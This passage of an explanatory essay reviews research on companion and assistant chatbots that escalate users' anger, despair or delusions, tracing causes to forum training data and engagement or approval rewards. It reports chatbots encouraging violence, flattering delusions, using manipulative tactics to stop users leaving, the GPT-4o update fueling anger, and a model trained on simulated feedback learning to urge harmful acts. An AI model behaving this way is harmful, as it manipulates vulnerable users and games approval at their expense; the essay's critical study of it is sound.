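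Only the antagonist results for the healthy and anxious groups are statistically significant, though. The participants also picked their own characters, so those who chose villains presumably enjoy them. No comparison group spent the ten minutes doing something else, and a game of cards might have cheered the participants up just as much. An antagonist in a story also doesn't necessarily escalate anything in the user's real life, whereas the interviewee whose anger grew had come to vent and ended up in a fight with the chatbot.

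Depression scores fell during the chatting week in the depressed and mildly distressed groups. Deng and colleagues report that the mildly distressed group's scores rose again once the chatting stopped, and they warn that short-term relief can hide later deterioration. The published statistics for that rebound are inconsistent. A test statistic of 1.05 would normally give a p-value of about 0.29, well short of significance, but the paper reports 0.04. The group had only ten people.

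Even a solid rebound would be hard to interpret. The characters were gone by then, so if participants felt worse, it could be because the characters had done delayed harm, or because they had been helping and the participants missed them.

### Nineteen users who came to harm

Two weeks is too short to see the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, a general assistant, but some users had turned it into a romantic partner or a character.

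A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters about 78% of the time. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next few messages, and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient.

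This resembles the feedback loop in the toy model, with affection in place of anger. It doesn't prove that the chatbot's declarations kept people talking, because users who already planned to have a long conversation may also be more inclined to talk about love.

The chatbots discouraged self-harm much more often than violence. The researchers checked by hand 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts and 82 in which they expressed thoughts of violence towards others. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of the self-harm cases, and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. They discouraged violence in only 17% of the violence cases. The paper says they encouraged it in 33% of cases in some places and 17% in another. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that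 he try to bring her back first, and take revenge with her afterwards if he still wanted to.

Moore and colleagues chose these logs because something had gone wrong, and they left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users get such replies. The chatbots showed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, but there was no comparison group, and they may have been just as sycophantic with people who came to no harm. The sycophancy category also includes summarising what the user has just said, which good counsellors do all the time. The logs do show that a chatbot can go along with a user's delusions and violent plans over thousands of messages.

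### Dark fiction as an outlet

People have long enjoyed violent and miserable stories, and role-play lets them take part in them. Nearly a third of the chat sessions Zhang and colleagues collected included risky or dark role-play. If dark content were harmful in itself, the people who produce the most of it should be doing worst.

Deng and colleagues found that a moderation tool flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges, mostly for violence and harassment, compared with 6 to 12% in the more vulnerable groups. The healthy group's mood stayed fairly stable all week. Dark content also became less common across all participants, with harassment falling from about 8% of exchanges on the first day to under 4% on the seventh. This doesn't show that violent stories protect anyone, since those users were healthy to begin with, but it suggests that a chatbot that refused all dark fiction would mostly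 interrupt people who are fine.

Role-play doesn't always stay fictional for the user. One of the 19 users Moore and colleagues studied started out writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. In Deng and colleagues' study, a participant from the most distressed group asked a character based on Walter White, the drug lord in the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The character chose death and argued for it. The participant's mood rating didn't change, and the question may have been only a fan's curiosity about the plot, but someone thinking about their own death could have typed the same words.

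## Did chatbots learn escalation from internet forums?

Endorsement has the best evidence of harm to angry users, and comment threads are an obvious place for a chatbot to have picked it up. For forum data to be the cause of escalation, four things have to be true:

1. Developers trained conversational models heavily on forum threads.
2. People on forums tend to side with heated posts.
3. Models trained on those threads learn to do the same.
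4. The habit survives post-training, the later round that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### Where early chatbots got their conversations

A conversational model needs examples of one person writing and another replying. Forums have billions of these exchanges, which are public and already in order.

Google's LaMDA was one of the best-known early chatbots. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that half of the model's pretraining data was dialogue from public forums, and the other half was general web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. The data totaled 1.56 trillion words and included 1.12 billion dialogues averaging about 12 messages each.

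In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pretrained Facebook's BlenderBot on 1.5 billion examples, all from Reddit. In each example, the model had to produce a user's comment, given the whole thread that led up to it.

Both models are old now, and neither powered the apps in the lawsuits. But Character.AI's founders, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, worked on LaMDA at Google and co-wrote its paper. They therefore knew how to build a chatbot from forum dialogue, though that doesn't show that they did so again at Character.AI.

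Kentucky's lawsuit alleges only that Character.AI used huge uncurated collections of internet text. For *PIPPA*, Gosling and Dale (2023) collected about 26,000 Character.AI conversations and noticed that the chatbots wrote longer messages than the users did. They suggested that the company might have trained its model on good-quality role-play, which tends to be wordier than casual chat. Neither the lawsuit nor the paper shows how much of the training data came from forums, fiction or the company's own users.

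### Who answers a hostile comment?

The most direct evidence on how forum users treat heated posts comes from Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019 for their ToxiChat dataset, deliberately including many hostile ones. Paid workers marked which comments were offensive, meaning toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, and whether each reply agreed with the earlier comments, disagreed with them or did neither.

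About 42% of the human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of the replies to inoffensive comments. Automatic classification of 5 million threads also showed about three times as much agreement with offensive comments, consistently over six months.

The labels are noisy. The workers' agreement about stance was only 0.22 out of 1, and the researchers counted a reply as agreeing if two of the five workers said it did. This lenient rule could inflate both percentages, but it would have to inflate one far more than the other to produce a threefold gap. The combined labels also matched a careful annotator's well on a sample of 40 threads.

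Baheti and colleagues suspect that replies agree more with offensive comments because most people who dislike such a comment don't bother to answer it. In a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people read an offensive comment and 200 of them agree with it. If 20 of those 200 reply, and only 28 of the other 800 do, then 42% of the replies agree with the comment even though 80% of its readers don't.

A model trained on this thread learns only from the 48 replies, because the 952 people who scrolled past left no text. But a chatbot has to answer every message, including the ones most people would have left alone, and its only examples of how to do so come from the minority who chose to join in.

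This finding is hard to apply to the users in the lawsuits, however, because a message can be angry or despairing without being offensive. Someone furious that their sister announced their job loss at dinner may write nothing offensive, and "I'm useless and nothing is ever going to change" doesn't attack anyone else. ToxiChat therefore provides some evidence about hostile anger but almost none about despair. Its threads also average only about three comments, which is too short to show a conversation getting nastier over time.

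Forums also differ a lot. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters give verdicts for or against them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tests language models on 200 posts from this forum because these posts typically have no single correct answer.

In the case of the rubbish left in a park, a model that faithfully copied Reddit would have flattered the user less than GPT-4o did. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between AI models and humans overall, so something other than imitating forum users must be making chatbots more agreeable, at least in the case of general assistants.

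Forums also contain a lot of kindness. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) used 1,000 posts from people seeking support on seven Reddit forums, including r/offmychest and r/mentalhealth. Its examples of human empathy were the top-voted comments of at least 100 words under each post. Because voters selected these replies, the typical reply may be much worse. Still, training on these forums exposes a model to many thoughtful replies to people in despair.

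Forum users therefore side with heated posts in hostile threads, but not in some large communities. A model trained on all of them learns many different reactions, and the conversation so far affects which one it produces.

### What the models picked up

Baheti and colleagues had two models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, write the next comment in the same 2,000 threads. DialoGPT is a small model whose conversational training came from 147 million Reddit threads, and GPT-3 is OpenAI's much larger model from 2020. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

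This fits the prediction that a forum-trained model should show the problem before any reward training. Neither model was rewarded for engagement or given a character card, so a chatbot can favour hostile comments without either. The models' preference was weaker than the threefold gap among humans, so they seem to have reproduced the human pattern without exaggerating it.

The GPT-3 result deserves some caution because the researchers told the model that it was continuing a Reddit conversation, so it may simply have imitated Reddit. DialoGPT was given no such instruction, but about a quarter of its replies made no sense in context.

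Another clue comes from replies LaMDA gave before fine-tuning (the extra training that followed pretraining), some of which Thoppilan and colleagues published. When somebody asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the model answered, "Why was it removed?" That reply only makes sense as a comment beneath a deleted post.

#### Cleaning up the language

DialoGPT's developers had tried to prevent bad behaviour by leaving out threads that contained offensive phrases. This worked on the swearing, as only about 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users'.

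It did much less to reduce the offensiveness itself. In a later test on 500 hostile threads, a classifier judged 29.6% of DialoGPT's replies offensive, compared with 29.8% for Reddit users on a different set of 500. The model had learned to be about as offensive as its sources, but in cleaner language.

BlenderBot's developers took another approach and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 polite conversations between paid workers. Baheti and colleagues had people judge its replies to 250 hostile threads:

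| Judgment of the reply | DialoGPT | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 26.0% | 13.6% |
| Agrees with the hostile comment | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| Disagrees with it | 7.2% | 14.4% |

BlenderBot was about half as offensive. It also agreed more often, but with 250 threads that difference could easily be chance. BlenderBot was the larger model and its replies made more sense, so it took sides more often, both agreeing and disagreeing. The polite conversations clearly didn't eliminate the agreement.

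In one thread, a commenter insulted a man called Blake while admitting to not knowing who he was. BlenderBot joined in and added, "I hope he gets what's coming to him."

It is fairer to compare versions of the same model. When the researchers trained DialoGPT further on inoffensive replies, its offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but its agreement with hostile comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When they instead trained it on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral, agreement fell to 9.0%. The automatic classifier used to produce these figures misses a lot of agreement, so the true agreement rates are higher. The rise in agreement is also only slightly larger than chance would explain.

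I think this is the most useful result in the paper. If developers fix a forum-trained model's tone but not its stance, they could get a chatbot that calmly agrees with hostile people. Juneja and Lomidze saw something close to this in Replika, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Replika's behavior had the same cause.

#### Adding forum text to the same model

DialoGPT, GPT-3 and BlenderBot differ in size, training and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of forum data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a small language model, Olmo-1B, from scratch several times, using the same clean web text but varying the amount of added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan text ranged from none to 25% of the total.

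The researchers then gave the models openings to continue and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. On one standard set of openings, the model trained on no 4chan text scored 41.4 and the model trained on 10% 4chan text scored 49.5. On another set, the scores were 31.2 and 46.1. Only the amount of forum text changed, so it must have caused the increase. But the scores measure only toxicity, and a reply can endorse a grievance without toxic language.

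### What post-training changes

Everything so far concerns models with little or no post-training, but the chatbots people use today have had a lot of it.

A modest amount of labelled data cut LaMDA's unsafe replies by more than half. Thoppilan and colleagues had paid workers label more than 48,000 messages as safe or unsafe, then used the labels to train the model to detect and discard its own unsafe replies. The share of replies that raters judged safe rose from 88.0% to 95.2%. Increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised the safe share by only about three percentage points.

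The researchers' examples are less reassuring about despair. When someone wrote that they felt depressed and asked what to do, the untuned model suggested a shower, a walk, calling a friend and, if that didn't work, seeing a psychiatrist. The tuned model suggested watching stand-up comedy so that they would "forget about it". The researchers chose this one exchange, so it doesn't show that safety training makes such replies worse in general. But they understood safety as avoiding harmful suggestions, bias and misinformation, and a model can improve on all of these without getting better at talking to a depressed person.

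Discarding bad replies also may not stop the model from writing them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that some prompts could still lead them to produce it. A hostile user's messages are prompts of this kind.

#### Emotions inside a recent model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a modern model. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general assistant made by Anthropic, where they work.

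As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers wanted to find the pattern in these numbers that corresponds to each of 171 emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories per emotion, each about a character who feels it, without using the word itself. Then they averaged the activations over the stories, ignoring the opening words, where the emotion might not be apparent yet:

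anger vector = average activations in the angry stories − average activations across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that varied a lot in unemotional text, since those had little to do with feelings. The result is a direction in the space of the model's activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the model is representing anger at that moment. The researchers stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

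The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt really great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was much more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how a model keeps two people's emotions apart by having it write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost unrelated, set for the other speaker's. The same two sets appeared when the speakers were labeled only "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to use the same vectors for any character, presumably including a vampire boyfriend described in a character card.

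The other-speaker vectors also contain hints of how to react. When the researchers artificially strengthened the vector for "the other speaker is angry" and sent the model a plain greeting, it apologised. With the vector for fear, it offered reassurance. They then checked which of the speaker's own emotions each of these vectors most resembled:

| The other speaker is | Most similar emotions in the present speaker |
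|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry, guilty, docile |
| Nervous | Impatient, grumpy, irritated |
| Afraid | Valiant, paranoid, vigilant |

These similarities are modest, at most 0.36 where 1 would be identical, but they don't look like simple mirroring. The learned response to anger is closer to submission than to shouting back, which fits the weak mirroring of anger in the Reddit screenshots. Submission is also risky, because a docile character may agree with whatever an angry user says about their parents. The response to nervousness looks worse, and the researchers point out that it could make the other person more nervous.

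#### What survived from pretraining

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the model as it was after pretraining alone. The pattern of emotions just before a reply was similar in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training had adjusted the emotional patterns the model already had, without replacing them.

The adjustment mostly made intense, outward emotions such as exuberance, enthusiasm and spite less active, while brooding, gloom and sadness became more active. The shift was about the same whether or not the prompt was emotional.

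A less spiteful model is better for angry users. A gloomier one could make a user's despair worse, but in the researchers' example the gloomier model responded better. A user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The pretrained model expressed some concern, but also said it was honoured and talked about maintaining "our special connection". The post-trained model, whose activations were gloomier, called the isolation a warning sign.

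The experiments on sycophancy are more worrying. In one, a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters. The model normally gave several reasons to doubt this, but when its "loving" vector was strengthened, it told the user that their art connected past, present and future, and asked what they would love to paint next. Strengthening "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, while weakening it made the model so harsh that it swore and shouted at the painter to see a psychiatrist.

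So increasing a model's internal calm doesn't reliably make it calm users down. The result also seems to conflict with Chi and colleagues' finding that soothing and endorsement were almost unrelated in GPT-5.6's replies. The two findings may be compatible, because the models are different and changing a model's activations directly is much cruder than giving it a one-line persona.

The study supports the claim that emotional habits from pretraining persist in the finished model. It doesn't show which part of the internet they came from, because pretraining text includes novels, news and conversations as well as forum posts, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Anthropic also trains Claude to be a careful assistant, whereas a companion app's post-training might damp the intense emotions less, or even strengthen them.

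### Fiction and role-play logs

Fiction and role-play logs are a more plausible source of some of the behaviour than forum threads, because they look more like a chat with a character. They contain a persona, a scene or two people who stay in role for hours, which are rare in forum threads.

Gosling and Dale's PIPPA dataset consists of Character.AI chats that volunteers saved with a small program and donated, starting in December 2022. It has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, and over a million messages. Its purpose was to fine-tune Pygmalion, a family of openly available role-play models. Models train on this kind of data at a later stage than forum text, and it contains examples of the same task they will perform with users.

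The median conversation has 10 turns, but the mean is about 40 because a few are extremely long. The longest has 11,491 turns, about 1% of the dataset. If a developer trains on all of the data equally, the model learns disproportionately from the most devoted users.

A chatbot also wrote half of every conversation in PIPPA, so a model trained on it learns from Character.AI's replies, including any that made an angry user angrier. Escalation could therefore spread from Character.AI to other developers' chatbots. Gosling and Dale warn that they did not check all the logs thoroughly and that some may contain unsuitable material. Their analysis covers the length of the chats and the types of character, with anime, fantasy and action the most common, but it doesn't measure emotion, so we don't know whether role-play logs contain more escalation than Reddit does.

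Role-play data could explain some chatbot behavior that forum data explains badly. A character who says it can't live without the user sounds much more like a romance novel than a comment thread. A character who insults the user could come from either kind of data. Forum replies still seem a better fit than fantasy adventures for the calm "yes, she did it to humiliate you", though rewarding agreeable answers in training could produce that reply without either.

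### Would leaving out forum text help?

The obvious fix is to remove hostile forums from the training data. Li and colleagues found that this can backfire. They took their models with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text, and tried several ways of making each one less toxic. Lower scores are better:

| What the researchers did after pretraining | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
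|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Trained it on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Pushed its activations weakly away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Pushed its activations strongly away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model whose training data included 4chan started out worse and ended up better every time. The strongest push, which produced the 2.6, also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The weak push had almost no effect on prediction.

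Their explanation is that a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so that the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as

the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all the other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data was badly entangled, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is entangled with, say, slang or strong opinions, pushing the model away from toxicity damages those as well. A model that has seen plenty of toxic text can represent it separately, which makes it easier to suppress.

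When 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data, toxicity after the push began to rise again. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the best amount may differ for larger ones. It's not clear that agreement with a user's grievances would behave the same way as toxicity.

A filter for toxic text would probably miss calmly worded endorsements, just as filtering out offensive phrases didn't stop DialoGPT from agreeing with offensive people.

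A much better test would be to train the same character chatbot twice, with and without forum threads, and run both versions through the same long conversations with angry and despairing users. There may be no published experiment of this kind, and Li and colleagues' comes closest. Testing small models this way would be inexpensive, since each of their training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 high-end chips. Models that small would converse clumsily, but they could still show whether removing the threads reduces endorsement.

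Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers add pretraining text that shows healthy emotional regulation and resilience. They want some of it to feature AI characters, so that the model connects the behaviour with its own role. They prefer this to punishing emotional language later in training, which might only teach a model to hide its emotional processing. They haven't tested the proposal, but it is compatible with Li and colleagues' results because it doesn't require developers to remove any text.

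Good examples of disagreement may be hard to find on forums. When Baheti and colleagues searched 5 million Reddit threads for training material, they kept about 75,000 replies that clearly agreed with the previous comment, but found only about 10,000 that clearly disagreed. Their classifier was bad at recognising disagreement, so the real imbalance is probably smaller. Even so, replies that disagree kindly with an angry person must be rarer still, and developers might have to pay people to write them.

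## Training chatbots to keep people talking

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their developers have a reason to reward a chatbot for holding people's attention. That reward would add to whatever the model had already learned from forums and novels. Most companies don't publish their methods, but Chai Research, whose app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people, has published one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned users' behaviour into a reward and tested the result on its customers.

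### From behaviour to a score

The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on novels and other literature. They found that ordinary conversation data led to bland replies, which is a small piece of evidence for fiction as a source of dramatic chatbots. The rest of the method has four steps:

1. The software logs what each user does after a reply: whether they write again, press the button for a different reply, or give it a star rating.
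2. It turns this behaviour into a label. In one version, the label is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and 0 if not. With K = 1, a reply succeeds if the user answers it at all.
3. A reward model learns to predict the label from the reply and the recent conversation. Its score is the estimated probability that the label will be 1.
4. When a user writes, the chatbot drafts four replies, and the software sends the one with the highest score.

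The method is inexpensive because nobody has to read and rate the replies. The researchers had 50 million partial conversations to draw on. The method only chooses between the chatbot's drafts, so the chatbot's internal numbers never change.

### Four replies to an angry message

Suppose the chatbot drafts the four replies below for the user whose sister announced their job loss over dinner. Each reply's score is the estimated chance that the user will send at least two more messages without asking for a different reply. The scores are invented.

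| Draft reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | 0.40 |
| "Ouch. Sleep on it, then ring her tomorrow and ask why she said it." | 0.55 |
| "Having that announced over dinner would sting. Did she know it was a secret?" | 0.71 |
| "She did it to humiliate you. What else has she done to you over the years?" | 0.82 |

The software sends the last reply. It endorses the user's guess about the sister and asks for more grievances, which an angry person usually has. Nobody at the company wrote a rule to encourage family feuds, but the reward model can learn to favour such replies from data showing that people keep typing after them.

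The advice to sleep on it may be the best of the four, but it is at a disadvantage because a user who follows it puts the phone down and goes to bed. The log then looks the same as if the user had got bored and left, so the label is 0.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts can make a rare kind of reply common. If one draft in ten is provocative and provocative drafts always score highest, a chatbot that chooses from four drafts will send a provocative one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4). With 16 drafts, it will send one 81% of the time. If provocative drafts always score lowest, users will see one only when all four drafts are provocative, which happens once in 10,000 messages. The effect of choosing between drafts therefore depends on how real users respond to provocation.

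### What Chai's tests measured

For most of the tests, Irvine and colleagues compared the chatbot with and without a reward model over about twelve hours. They report that conversations became up to 70% longer. For retention, meaning the share of users who are still chatting on a given later day, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and found an improvement of just over 30%. One 30-day test compared three reward models, each with a different target:

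| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The two headline figures therefore come from different groups of users, since those with 30% better retention had conversations only 17% longer. The reward for keeping people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so that pattern would be worth checking in a repeat experiment. The paper is also unfinished in places, with an X where some results should be.

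Going from 4 drafts to 16 lengthened conversations by nearly 14%, but the researchers stayed with 4 because extra drafts cost money and slow the chatbot down. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by about 3%.

None of these tests measured emotion. The researchers recorded messages, retries, star ratings and returning users, so we don't know whether the winning replies were angrier, gloomier or more agreeable than the losing ones. Conversations could have lasted longer for other reasons, such as better jokes. Linking Chai's results to escalation would require evidence that angry or despairing users keep talking when a chatbot makes them feel worse.

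### What happens when a user says goodbye

The closest evidence comes from conversations that users are trying to end. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies to the goodbyes and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories.

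The rate was 59% of replies at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%, which De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette was much higher than anyone on the team had expected (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025). The rate was zero at the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish.

Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to cling to its users, but the study doesn't show that engagement training caused the clinging in other apps. The clinging could also come from the roles the chatbots play, since many of these characters are possessive boyfriends, and possessive boyfriends in novels also grab people by the arm. Chai, the company with the published engagement reward, had the lowest rate of the five, which doesn't fit the engagement explanation well. But Chai may have changed its method by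 2025, and we don't know what methods the others use.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to quit the app.

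| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says that leaving would hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
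| Physically restrains the user, in the story | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

The sixth category, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and the experiments didn't include it. The six categories' shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

All five tactics kept people chatting, but enjoyment didn't explain why. The hint worked mainly through curiosity. According to a 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute, curiosity had less effect when people thought they were being deliberately manipulated. Anger also contributed, since people who got a manipulative reply tended to be angrier, and angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words, though they didn't stay longer. In a sample of people who wrote back, about a third of those whom the chatbot had "grabbed" reacted negatively, including one who asked whether it was threatening them.

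Under Chai's simplest label, that question counts as a success because the user answered. An engagement reward scores an indignant user's reply the same as an absorbed user's, so it could in principle favour replies that make people angry. The study is the best experimental support for the engagement explanation, but it has big limitations. Its participants were angry with the chatbot and had not arrived angry about something else. They rated their anger afterwards, and the researchers didn't vary it directly, so its link with the extra messages is only a correlation. The study also didn't measure despair.

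### Wouldn't hostile chatbots lose their users?

One objection is that a company that rewarded its chatbot for bringing users back next month should end up with fewer needy and coercive replies. Those replies got people to send a few more messages, but they also made people much more likely to say they'd quit (last column of the table). Chai's star ratings support the objection too. Reward models trained to avoid replies with one or two stars, which presumably include most insults, made conversations about 10% longer, while one trained to pick out four-star replies made hardly any difference.

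The objection is weaker for mild friction. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared ways for a chatbot to give people feedback on their decisions. Polite feedback aroused less anger, but participants described being bored. A chatbot that let slip what seemed to be its real thoughts provoked more resistance but also more surprise, and some people commented on its humour and personality. Training that rewards holding users' attention might preserve some of this friction.

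Two studies from Meta measured tone directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart emojis as the signal. Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can attach a heart to a reply, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight that reward had.

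With the heaviest weight, users gave 28% more hearts than with no weight. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A sentiment classifier found the replies more positive, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks. In a published example with an unhappy user, the higher-scoring reply adds that tough times are temporary and offers a list of places to get help. This is the opposite of deepening someone's despair, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

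The same version also scored worse on helpfulness and safety. People often give a heart at the end of a chat, so the model began saying "bye" about four times as often, sometimes in reply to a greeting. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding hearts taught the model to end chats, which is the opposite of what the clinging companions do. A reward for further messages would presumably teach it to prolong them. Both methods are "engagement training", but it makes little sense to predict their effects together.

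*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the products closest to those in the lawsuits: the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions of the model. Paid annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and their choices provided the main reward in training. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

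Over those 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. This fits the idea that engagement favours warmth. But the developers changed many things between versions, so the rise in positive sentiment is weaker evidence than Han and colleagues' three-way comparison. They also didn't report separately on angry or despairing users. The drop in preachiness is welcome if it means fewer lectures, but less so if the chatbot also stops questioning people's conclusions.

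The developers trained the model on one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so training did not penalize a reply that pleased the user at first but left them worse off twenty messages later. They also tried to stop the model from overusing emojis by hiding emojis from the reward model, but the average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was copying the style of earlier turns and that training strengthened this tendency. A bad mood might spread through a conversation in the same way, but nobody has checked whether anger does.

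### The GPT-4o update

If engagement and approval mostly reward warmth, a chatbot may warmly agree with things it shouldn't. The best-known case involved a general assistant, ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version tried to please people by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

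OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

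The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' verdict and released it. The release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company's ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance wasn't part of the release process either. If ordinary people miss endorsement as often as Chi and colleagues' raters did, users who try out a model will probably miss its sycophancy too.

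The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began the rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI itself said that a change in post-training made its chatbot fuel anger, and nothing from Chai or Meta includes a comparable statement. The evidence is still weak because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once, and published no figures on how much angrier or unhappier users became. A thumbs-up also measures approval of a reply, which doesn't necessarily lead to a longer chat.

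### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when user tests look good, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Meta's developers also came to distrust user signals. Nie and colleagues cite the ChatGPT episode and report that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Users also tended not to press the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so a model trained on these ratings learned to favour long answers over questions. That would be bad when a user is angry, since asking what happened is often a sensible way to start.

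One of Meta's own releases also went wrong. Its replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time, as scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but use of the characters fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. They also do not train the chatbot directly on predictions of whether users will give a thumbs up or down or send another message. They use those predictions only to help pick example replies for it to learn from, so users' reactions still have some influence.

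### Is warm agreement the problem?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how harmful a chatbot could become when trained on users' approval. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and trained it over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about a strong urge to do something harmful, such as commit violence or take drugs, and gave better ratings to replies that supported the idea. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users to act on these urges.

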